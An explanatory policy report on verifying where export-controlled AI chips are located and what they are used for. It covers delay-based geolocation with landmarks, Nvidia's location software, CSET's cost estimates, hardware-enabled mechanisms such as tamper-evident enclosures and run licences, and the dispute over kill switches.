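An auditor can truthfully certify that a T9 answered a challenge in Johor on 5 December, and the chip can be in Shenzhen the next day. A sale needs a buyer and usually leaves some paperwork, but a move may need only a van and an air freight booking, and it changes nothing inside the chip. Somebody therefore has to check the location repeatedly, because a move can go unnoticed until the next check. With yearly visits, the T9s could work in Shenzhen for most of a year before anyone noticed.

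### Ways to check a location

| Method | What it relies on | Realistic interval | How a dishonest operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | The operator's word | As often as the rules demand | Lie |
| On-site inspection | A person who challenges the chip in the building | Months | Bring the chips back for the visit, given enough warning |
| Return request | Delivery of a chosen chip to an official | Occasional | Fly the chip back in time |
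| Satellite positioning | A receiver and an antenna | Continuous | Broadcast false signals |
| Timed signals | The speed of light | Hours or days | Copy the chip's key |

Avellar describes return requests as a cheaper substitute for inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already remove faulty GPUs, and staff at one US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% a year of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s. But a smuggler might still meet the deadline by flying a requested chip from Shenzhen back to Malaysia, which takes about four hours, and posting it from Johor.

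Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing, with errors of about 3 to 100 metres according to IAPS, but it is poorly suited to data centres. The signals are weak indoors, equipment costing about $200 can imitate GPS, and data-centre GPUs don't normally have a receiver. The Entity Attestation Token's location claim doesn't solve this, because a T9 without a receiver could only sign coordinates that the operator's software gave it.

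Europe's Galileo satellites add a cryptographic proof to their signals, which makes the signals harder to forge. IAPS suggests using these signals as a supplement at sites near a restricted border, where the owner would have to install antennas. This would stop crude forgeries, but an operator could leave the antenna in Johor and relay its signals over a network to T9s in Shenzhen, unless the receiver had a trustworthy clock that revealed the delay.

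Machines can also regularly check whether their neighbours are still there, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This shows that the machines are together, but not where they are. The check would catch someone who sold eight GPUs out of 1,000, but it would miss the Johor company if the company moved all the machines in its building together.

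### From a reply time to a distance

A timed check uses a landmark, which is a server at a known place. One measurement works like this:

1. The landmark notes the time and sends the T9 a nonce.
2. The CPU in the T9's server passes the nonce to the T9, which signs it.
3. The CPU returns the signature, and the landmark notes the time again.
4. The landmark checks the signature against the T9's certificate and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

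The landmark's own clock supplies both times, so the T9 doesn't need a clock. If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d can't be more than

d = v × t / 2

Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of up to 100 km in fibre, or 150 km in a vacuum. Estimates usually use the fibre figure, but the vacuum figure is safer if the operator might use a radio or laser link for part of the route.

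Suppose three landmarks time a T9 in Johor:

| Landmark | Fastest reply | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.5 ms | 150 km | 225 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| Jakarta | 14 ms | 1,400 km | 2,100 km |

The T9 must be inside all three circles. The Singapore circle lies entirely within the other two, so it alone limits where the T9 could be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, far outside the circle. But the circle contains southern Johor, all of Singapore and some Indonesian islands, so the measurement rules out China but doesn't establish that the T9 is in Malaysia.

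If the Singapore landmark were offline, the chip's possible location would be the area where the Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta circles overlap. At fibre speed, the Kuala Lumpur circle reaches into southern Thailand, but the Jakarta circle excludes that part. The overlap would still exclude China, but it would include most of the Malay Peninsula and part of Sumatra.

Real replies are slower than the formula's minimum because cables bend and equipment along the way adds delays. IAPS recommends that each landmark take about 20 measurements and keep the fastest, because congestion can only slow a reply. Landmarks would also time one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. The resulting distance limit is tighter than the physical one, and about 95% of those measurements should fall within it.

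The tighter limit can be wrong if an operator has a private fibre line that avoids congestion and detours. Replies could then reach the landmarks faster than expected, making a distant chip seem closer than it is. Even on that line, signals can't travel faster than the physical limit allows. An official could therefore use the tighter limit to choose sites for inspection and the physical limit to decide whether the evidence excludes China.

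### How signing time blurs the result

The landmark's measurement can't separate travel time from the time the T9 spends signing. If signing takes 10 ms, the reply reaches Singapore after 11.5 ms and the radius of the fibre circle grows from 150 km to 1,150 km, which still excludes Shenzhen. If signing takes 30 ms, the radius is 3,150 km and the circle includes Shenzhen.

To exclude Shenzhen, the whole reply has to arrive within 26 ms at fibre speed, or about 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. Taiwan is much harder because the strait between it and mainland China is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark on the Taiwanese coast there would need a reply within 1.3 ms, including the time taken to sign it.

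A forum post, *AI Compute Governance*, proposes separating the cryptographic part of the delay from the network part. This is safe only if the official subtracts the shortest time in which the T9 could sign. Suppose the official subtracts 30 ms and the operator gets the T9 to sign in 5 ms. A T9 in Shenzhen would answer after 31 ms, and the official would calculate that it was 100 km from Singapore.

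Another option is to sign once, agree on a temporary key, and then time quick replies made with that key. If the CPU holds the temporary key, however, a CPU in Johor could answer every ping while the GPU sits in Shenzhen. IAPS therefore specifies that the CPU should only relay messages signed by the GPU and be unable to produce them itself. Fast replies would need a temporary key that stays inside the GPU, and probably new firmware to use it.

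### What the certificate and the timing each prove

The device certificate shows which key signed the reply, so the official can match the reply to one T9 in the registry. Without the certificate, the official would know only that some machine near Singapore had replied quickly.

Together, the signature and the timing defeat the relay in which servers in Johor forward challenges to T9s in Shenzhen. The nonce has to reach Shenzhen and the signature has to come back, which takes at least 26 ms in fibre, and the relay can only add to that. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls such timing one-sided evidence, because a host can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer.

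A slow reply therefore doesn't show that a T9 is in China. The network may be busy, or the operator may be delaying replies from chips that are still where they should be, so that slow ones won't stand out if the chips are later moved. A fast, valid reply should count as confirming the location, and any other result should leave it unconfirmed. IAPS would compare measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, which seems right, since one afternoon of delays on a Malaysian network shouldn't start an investigation.

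Regular measurements also give each chip a baseline. If a T9's fastest reply to Singapore has taken 1.5 ms for months and then takes 2.2 ms, someone may have moved it, even though both times are too short for the chip to be in China. IAPS cautions that a change in the data centre's connections could also slow the reply. To help tell which happened, an official could check whether reply times for the other T9s in the building changed on the same day.

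Neither the certificate nor the timing shows that the key is still inside the T9. To guard against copied keys, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*). Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

Alpay and Alpay fingerprint a GPU using tiny differences in how long each part of it takes to reach memory. In their test, they could tell an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but those are different products, and an inspector would need to tell one H100 from another. They rely on earlier research for that. A full snapshot of a B200 also takes about 2.5 seconds, long enough for a signal to cross the world many times. They argue that the fingerprint closes the gap that relays leave. It would do so only if the quick reply itself depended on the fingerprint, and in their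 tests they measured network timing separately.

Timing also doesn't show where a T9's customers are, since they can rent it from anywhere.

### Tests of accuracy

Someone has already run a timed location check on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, as landmarks, and Avellar describes it as a rudimentary version. Neither account gives a reply time or an error in kilometres, so they show that an H100 can take part in such a check but not how well the check would distinguish Johor from Batam, or Taiwan from China.

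Tests with published figures come from other machines:

| Test | Landmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in Europe | 80 | Typical error under 100 km |
| Computers in the United States | 450 | Similar precision |
| A rented machine, said to be in Sofia | 30 | Nearest circle 3,168 km in radius; 9 of 11 false locations rejected |
| A rented Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the stated site; all 11 false locations rejected |
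| A rented Nvidia B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the stated site; all 11 false locations rejected |

The first two results are from research that IAPS summarises. The European figure is a median, so half the errors were larger. The other three results are from Alpay and Alpay, and they show how much the results depend on having a landmark nearby. For the B200, the nearest landmark got a reply in 0.79 ms, so the chip was at most 79 km away from it. In the Sofia test, the landmarks were too far away to rule out Reykjavik.

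The B200 test began with 169 landmarks. One recorded an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers discarded it. An enforcement network would need to check its landmarks just as carefully, since an operator who controlled one could make it report any response time.

None of the last three tests timed a signature from a GPU. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed the server's response to an ordinary network connection. The results therefore show how accurately network timing alone can locate a machine, and a system that also waited for the GPU to sign would be less accurate.

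### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has built software that estimates where its GPUs are. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated the feature privately but not yet released it (*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*). The software uses the GPU's confidential-computing capabilities and would be an optional update that customers install.

The feature is part of Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the service reads data on usage, configuration and errors. It estimates location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as looking up an internet address in a location database. Such lookups usually get the country right but are less reliable for the city.

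Nvidia's location verification service will be available first on Blackwell GPUs. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech* quotes Reuters as saying that Nvidia was examining options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia's fleet-monitoring agent appears to be part of this service, and its attestation is also limited to Blackwell. The attestation data the agent collects has no location field, so Nvidia would have to infer a chip's location from the network connection.

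The customer decides whether to switch the software on. That makes sense for a cloud company that wants to find an overheating GPU, but a smuggler would not install it. The software could help enforce export rules if a licence required the buyer to run it and treated a GPU as unconfirmed once it stopped reporting. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

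### Findings and costs in "Tracking AI Chips"

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said they judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. All the other methods, including video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software, failed the security criterion.

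CSET's position conflicts with Avellar's rating of return requests as highly effective. CSET's argument is stronger as long as the deadline leaves time for a flight.

The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections didn't do better than timed signals in any of them. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed signals and would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. The simulation results also depend on assumptions about how often smugglers would manage to copy a key, which nobody knows.

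The cost depends mainly on the number of landmarks in the network. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* gives CSET's range as 39 to 500. IAPS estimates that each landmark costs about $25,000 a year, according to Transformer. At that price, 39 landmarks would cost just under $1 million a year, and 500 would cost $12.5 million. Avellar estimates that the firmware work would add less than $1 million.

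Grunewald estimated that a random inspection programme would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, the same as 100 landmarks. Inspections may be cheaper when there are few chips, but their cost rises with the number of chips and sites, while a landmark can check another thousand chips for almost nothing and can check them every day. But data-centre owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmarks, and the estimates don't seem to include the owners' staff time.

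Timed signals can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because an unpowered chip can't respond. Much smuggling happens at that stage. A registry's deadline for each chip's first response would narrow this gap, though the chips might reach China before the deadline.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. In July 2025 the association had joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first.

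Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account to *MIT Technology Review* in November. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

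This is one side's recollection of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but it fits what Nvidia has done in public. By May 2025 the company had acknowledged that sending limited data on a chip's location was technically feasible, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and it later built software that estimates which country a chip is in. It is therefore hard to argue that a rough, voluntary check is infeasible. A fairer objection is that no published test has tried timed signals against a determined operator with thousands of GPUs.

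Some critics accept that the method can work but worry about its side effects. Mark Dalton, writing for the R Street Institute, argues that a network path into the protected part of a GPU would create a vulnerability where customers most need security. Attackers could also target the landmarks by flooding them with traffic or tampering with delays.

Whether the first objection applies depends on the design. GPUs already sign nonces passed on by the CPU for ordinary attestation, and a location check that works the same way wouldn't require the GPU to have its own network connection. New firmware for the timed replies would still add code in a sensitive place, so outside researchers should examine it before it becomes compulsory. An attack on the landmarks would mostly cause missing answers rather than false confirmations, but officials would need a plan for a week in which half the chips in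 a country couldn't reach a landmark.

Foreign customers may distrust location checks even if they work well. TechInformed reports that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including possible tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. According to Transformer, Nvidia fears that such suspicions could reduce its market share. American location checks would also not cover buyers who avoided American chips.

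Supporters reply that a timed check reveals very little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it does not show the customer's work or the chip's exact location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies, not the government, would receive the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This eases concerns about surveillance, but companies would be the first to judge the evidence, and they may not want to report a good customer.

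Six companies that track sensitive shipments also back the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They know the subject well and might expect to gain business from the law.

### Whether existing chips are enough

Some existing GPUs are enough for a rough location check if their operator cooperates. Blackwell GPUs can already attest in normal mode. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update and that it wouldn't be much work. IAPS estimates that it could take as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, according to Transformer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate of two to four years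 for timed location checks.

Location checks are less certain to work on H100s. The demonstration shows that these chips can respond to a check, but few operators would switch them to confidential-computing mode every day for one. Some other controlled chips have no protected environment for signing, according to the R Street Institute, which cites CSET's report. Inspectors would have to check the location of those chips in person.

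CSET considered putting the signing function in ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. Ordinary software is the cheapest option and the easiest to tamper with. New hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as the compromise, though Dalton objects that this only makes firmware the least bad choice. That may be true, but the alternative for millions of existing chips is to rely on inspections and declarations.

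An owner might reinstall an older version of the firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against this is probably not secure enough, and that new chips might be needed. If the old version lacked the location feature, the GPU would stop responding and the official would notice. An old version with a flaw that exposed the key would be far worse, because the operator could copy the key.

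Existing chips can't rule out copied keys, but they make copying laborious because the operator would have to extract a separate key from every GPU it sold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that timed checks are a cheap deterrent, particularly for large projects, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

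## End use, and the facts that need new hardware

A timed signal can show that a T9 is near Johor, but not what it is computing there. Suppose two customers rent identical T9s and run the same translation model, one to translate novels and the other to translate intercepted military radio messages. Both chips load the same software and perform the same kinds of operation, so no measurement inside them would reveal the difference. End use depends on what people intend to do with the results. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents partly through hardware, therefore relies on a process outside the chip to decide whether an agent did harm.

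A chip can report only proxies for end use, meaning things it can measure that tend to go with a particular use:

| Proxy | What attestation gives today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software loaded | A fingerprint of the software that a confidential virtual machine started with | A record of the code and data it loaded afterwards |
| Hours run | Evidence that the chip answered at the moment of each challenge | A count of the hours in between that the operator can't reset |
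| Operations performed | Nothing | A signed total |
| Chips working together | At most, an optional list of NVSwitch connections | Signed records of links over ordinary networks |

A CPU's report also shows that a customer is using confidential computing. If anything, confidential computing makes end use harder to establish, because it hides the customer's data from the operator. The operator can still see how many T9s the customer rents, how much power they draw and how much traffic they send.

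Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on fuller records of a machine's software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the approach. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine starts with, and a temporary key signs any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the detailed logs can check them against the signatures.

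However, nothing forces the Johor company to keep the logging software on. It could log an innocent job on Monday, run something else on Tuesday and give the auditor only Monday's records. To notice the gap, the auditor would need to know how much the T9 had run in total.

### When training looks like serving a model

Training a large model can look very different from serving one (answering users' requests). Suppose a tenant trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 T9s. After each step, the chips have to combine their updates. At two bytes per parameter, the updates come to 140 GB for each copy of the model, so the network carries heavy bursts of traffic day and night for weeks. If the tenant only serves the model, a whole copy fits in one server, so the servers send each other little data, and their workload rises and falls with the users' waking hours. The Johor company could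 tell the two apart from its network traffic.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to recognise. A model attempts thousands of maths problems, software grades the attempts, and the model learns from the results. The chips that generate the attempts do the same work as chips that answer customers' questions. If 900 T9s generate answers and 100 T9s in another building update the model, the 900 chips look like part of a busy chatbot service.

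A developer with its own data centre could exploit this ambiguity. Petrie and Aarne give the example of one that declares 80% of its computing power as serving and 20% as training, while using all of it for a single training run. A developer could also describe the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

Software classifiers can look for signs of AI training in power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs in a cloud are training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both training and other work, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others.

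Power use alone is a weaker clue. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, and a climate simulation could draw the same. Detecting training also wouldn't show whether the November 2026 remote-access rule applies, because the rule exempts recommender systems, which companies also train.

The memory snapshots that Shavit (2023) proposed would come closer to showing end use. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, keep changing during training, but once the model is in service they should stay the same from one snapshot to the next until the company installs a new version. An inspector could also see whether the model recommends shoes or writes text, but not what a customer does with the text.

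### The main hardware proposals

More reliable evidence of end use would require changes to the chip or the parts around it. Researchers call these changes hardware-enabled mechanisms. In a January 2024 working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, discussed two mechanisms for limiting the use of exported chips: a licence that a chip needs in order to run, and a "fixed set" that limits which chips can work together (abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*). In the same month, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip.

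*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most detailed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the chip from tampering.

### Tamper evidence

An enclosure that shows signs of tampering would make it harder for an operator to copy a T9's key, sell the chip and go on answering challenges from Johor. In one design that Petrie and Aarne discuss, a conductive mesh runs through the enclosure's walls:

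1. When the T9 starts, a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which differ slightly from one enclosure to the next.
2. The T9 derives its signing key from the measurements.
3. If someone drills through the wall to probe the chip, the mesh changes and the T9 can no longer derive the key.
4. The T9 fails its next challenge, which gives an inspector a reason to visit.

The key then depends on an intact enclosure as well as on the chip. Deriving it may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the enclosure might also need sensors that react within milliseconds. The key will still work if someone ships the whole sealed unit to Shenzhen.

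Heat and repairs are practical problems for a sealed enclosure. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure or its cooling pipes. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate of the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement each year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure.

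Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. In April 2025 four products, from IBM and Private Machines, had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for security hardware. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably still defeat the best enclosures. Ansari argues for making tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than impossible. That seems right for export controls, because a smuggler would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving a mark on any.

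### A usage counter and a clock

To show how much work it has done since the last audit, a T9 needs a counter that only goes up, keeps its value when the power is off, and signs its total.

Suppose a T9 is as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days. It would perform about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations. If the operator's signed logs account for only 3.1 × 10²¹, the auditor knows that half the work is missing. The counter wouldn't show what that work was, but the operator would have to explain it.

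According to Ansari's summary of the RAND paper, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined cheat.

A guarantee processor could keep a separate count inside the enclosure. Engineers would have only one small processor to protect, but a flaw in it could make every count unreliable. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data passed through this processor. A flexHEG prototype measures power at high resolution instead. Those readings are difficult to falsify without altering the hardware, though they give only an estimate of the number of operations.

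### Signed records of links between chips

The remote-access rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so an official needs to know which chips work together. In the flexHEG design, chips can exchange data only after this procedure:

1. The operator declares which T9s will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to. It can also ask an outside body to approve the list.
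3. It creates a temporary key for its outgoing data and encrypts a copy for each chip on the list.
4. Only those chips can decrypt the data, and the approved list becomes the record of the links.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that encrypted links would also protect AI models from theft, which gives data centres a reason to want them even if no regulator required them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting the slower traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

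Such records would reveal a training run split between 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. They could miss a link between two sites that only divide customers' requests, because the GPUs at one site might never send data to those at the other. The rule could still treat the sites as linked, since the description of linked data centres includes balancing workloads.

Counting the operations behind a model is also difficult when many chips contribute. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If A adds its own 2,000 again, the total becomes 5,000. To avoid this, each chip would keep a list with a separate total for every contributor. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 MB.

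A developer could also save a half-trained model, restart the chips and load the model as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying large amounts of unexplained incoming data. If each run had a limit of 10²⁶ operations and each restart meant a three-month wait, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

### A licence that the chip must renew

A certificate, a counter and a link record all leave the decision about what to do next to people. A run licence would let the chip enforce part of the decision. It would work like this:

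1. The licensing office signs a message that contains one T9's identifier, an expiry date and perhaps a maximum number of operations.
2. The operator loads the message into the T9. It can arrive on a memory stick, so the T9 doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The T9 checks the signature and compares the limits with its own clock and counter.
4. When the licence runs out, the T9 stops or slows down until it gets a new one.

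The office could refuse to renew a licence unless the operator had passed its latest audit and installed current firmware. If licences lasted 90 days, a T9 smuggled to Shenzhen would stop working within 90 days unless somebody renewed its licence under false pretences. The office would therefore still need a registry of who had each chip. CNAS likewise expects on-chip mechanisms to need ownership tracking and some inspections.

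The clock matters because, if a chip counted only its working hours, an operator could collect renewals for a T9 that it secretly left switched off, then sell it with the saved hours still usable.

An attacker might also try to disable the circuit that checks the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking the licence separately. Ansari puts each block at fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would be exposed across the chip's surface, but an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them.

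Commercial products already use similar licences, according to CNAS, but AI chips would need much stronger protection. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) observes that enforcement mechanisms for AI chips are still largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. It also criticises them for only turning chips on or off, and proposes slowing chips by degrees, though its main concern is dangerous AI models rather than smuggling.

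*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing run licences and fixed sets without waiting for a full flexHEG. That makes sense for export controls, because licensing a chip requires much less information about its work than automatically checking its end use.

### What firmware alone could deliver

The table combines estimates from CNAS, Ansari, and Petrie and Aarne. A person-year is one person's work for a year.

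| Feature | With firmware alone | With new hardware | Estimated time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence | No | A sealed enclosure, perhaps added to existing servers | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 10 person-years of design |
| Usage counter | Perhaps a signed copy of existing counters | A protected counter and clock | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 years to become widespread | No separate estimate |
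| Link records | Perhaps, on programmable network cards | A guarantee processor that all traffic passes through | 2 to 4 years if it is easy to fit | 10 to 40 person-years for the processor, plus the computing power for encryption |
| Run licence | An early version | A hardened security module or embedded blocks | 18 months to 4 years | Under 1% of the chip's area for embedded blocks |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole flexHEG development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, excluding manufacturing. They guess that buyers might accept data-centre costs 1% to 2% higher in ordinary circumstances, and 5% higher if regulations required it.

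Firmware is the quickest route, and CNAS suggests starting with an early run licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. But an attacker with physical access may be able to get round it. Disturbing the voltage at exactly the right moment during start-up can make some chips skip the check of the maker's signature and load altered firmware. Many chips have defences against this, but the attacker can practise on as many T9s as it owns.

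Tarn could install licensing firmware on a T9 before shipping it. If Tarn instead offered the firmware as an update to a T9 already in Johor, the operator could decline it.

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics consider a run licence a kill switch. Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches, and in August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that building them into chips would help hackers and hostile actors.

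CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring or insecure back doors. The terms of a run licence can be public, so the operator can read them before buying. This addresses the objection about secrecy, but a documented off switch can still fail or attract attackers.

If the office can't cancel a licence early, a thief who steals its signing key can license smuggled chips but can't shut down anyone else's chips. An attack that stops the office from issuing licences is more worrying. If licences last 90 days and renewals fall evenly across that period, a ten-day outage would stop about 11% of the chips. Operators could avoid this by renewing a month early.

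Who controls the licences is a separate concern. A Malaysian hospital might reasonably fear that the United States would refuse renewals during a trade dispute. FlexHEG could require, for example, three of five governments to sign any change to the chip's rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see agreements between states as the technology's most distinctive use. Requiring several governments' signatures would reassure foreign buyers, but the United States might not want other governments to have a say in its export licences.

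Run licences carry a real risk of losing foreign customers. Nvidia could deny China's suspicions that the H20 had a kill switch, but it couldn't deny that a chip with a run licence has one. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and letting outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. This might show that the chips had no hidden switch, but buyers would still have to accept the run licence.

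Supporters also argue that better controls on each chip could allow more sales. O'Gara and colleagues suggest governments might then have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, though they concede regulators would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing ones. CNAS (2024) recommended exempting chips with defined security features from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech), written for an earlier set of US rules, proposed letting buyers in riskier countries import more chips if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. This argument is stronger for Malaysia, which might otherwise face tighter limits, than for China, which already faces them.

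Congress has moved away from compulsory run licences. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which Foster now co-sponsors, includes a clause that it may not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. As quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the clause limits only what the Act requires, so it wouldn't stop a chipmaker from adding a run licence voluntarily. The Action Fund nevertheless calls it a prohibition, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also reads the draft bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

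Nvidia has since accepted a milder form of compulsion. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service, for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A GPU that stops reporting won't shut down, but Nvidia could refuse to sell its owner more chips. That threat may be nearly as strong as a run licence for a company that needs new chips every year, but it is much weaker for a shell company that plans to make one large purchase and then disappear.

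### How long chips already sold will matter

Chips already in use will not get these hardware changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees, although owners might be able to add some features.

Shipment data give a rough idea of how long. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that pace continued and nobody retired an old chip, the chips in use today would provide half of the total after ten months, 10% after 33 months and 4% after 47 months. Petrie and Aarne estimate from the same data that a generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch.

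Designing the new features into chips adds an estimated one to four years, bringing the full wait to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers started today, chips without the features would remain important for the most advanced AI until between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in computing power would lengthen the wait. If total computing power doubled only every 20 months, today's chips would take five and a half years to fall to 10% of it.

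Old chips will matter for longer under rules with a fixed threshold. About 760 H100s reach the remote-access rule's limit, no matter how many faster chips exist elsewhere. Smugglers took an estimated 450,000 or more chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to reach that limit almost 600 times if they were all H100s. Old chips may also become more useful with age, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware.

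Owners could fit sealed enclosures or new network cards to some existing servers. An honest operator might agree to this in return for permission to buy more chips, but a smuggler would not. For chips already smuggled, officials will have to rely on investigators, sales records and whatever identifiers the makers kept.
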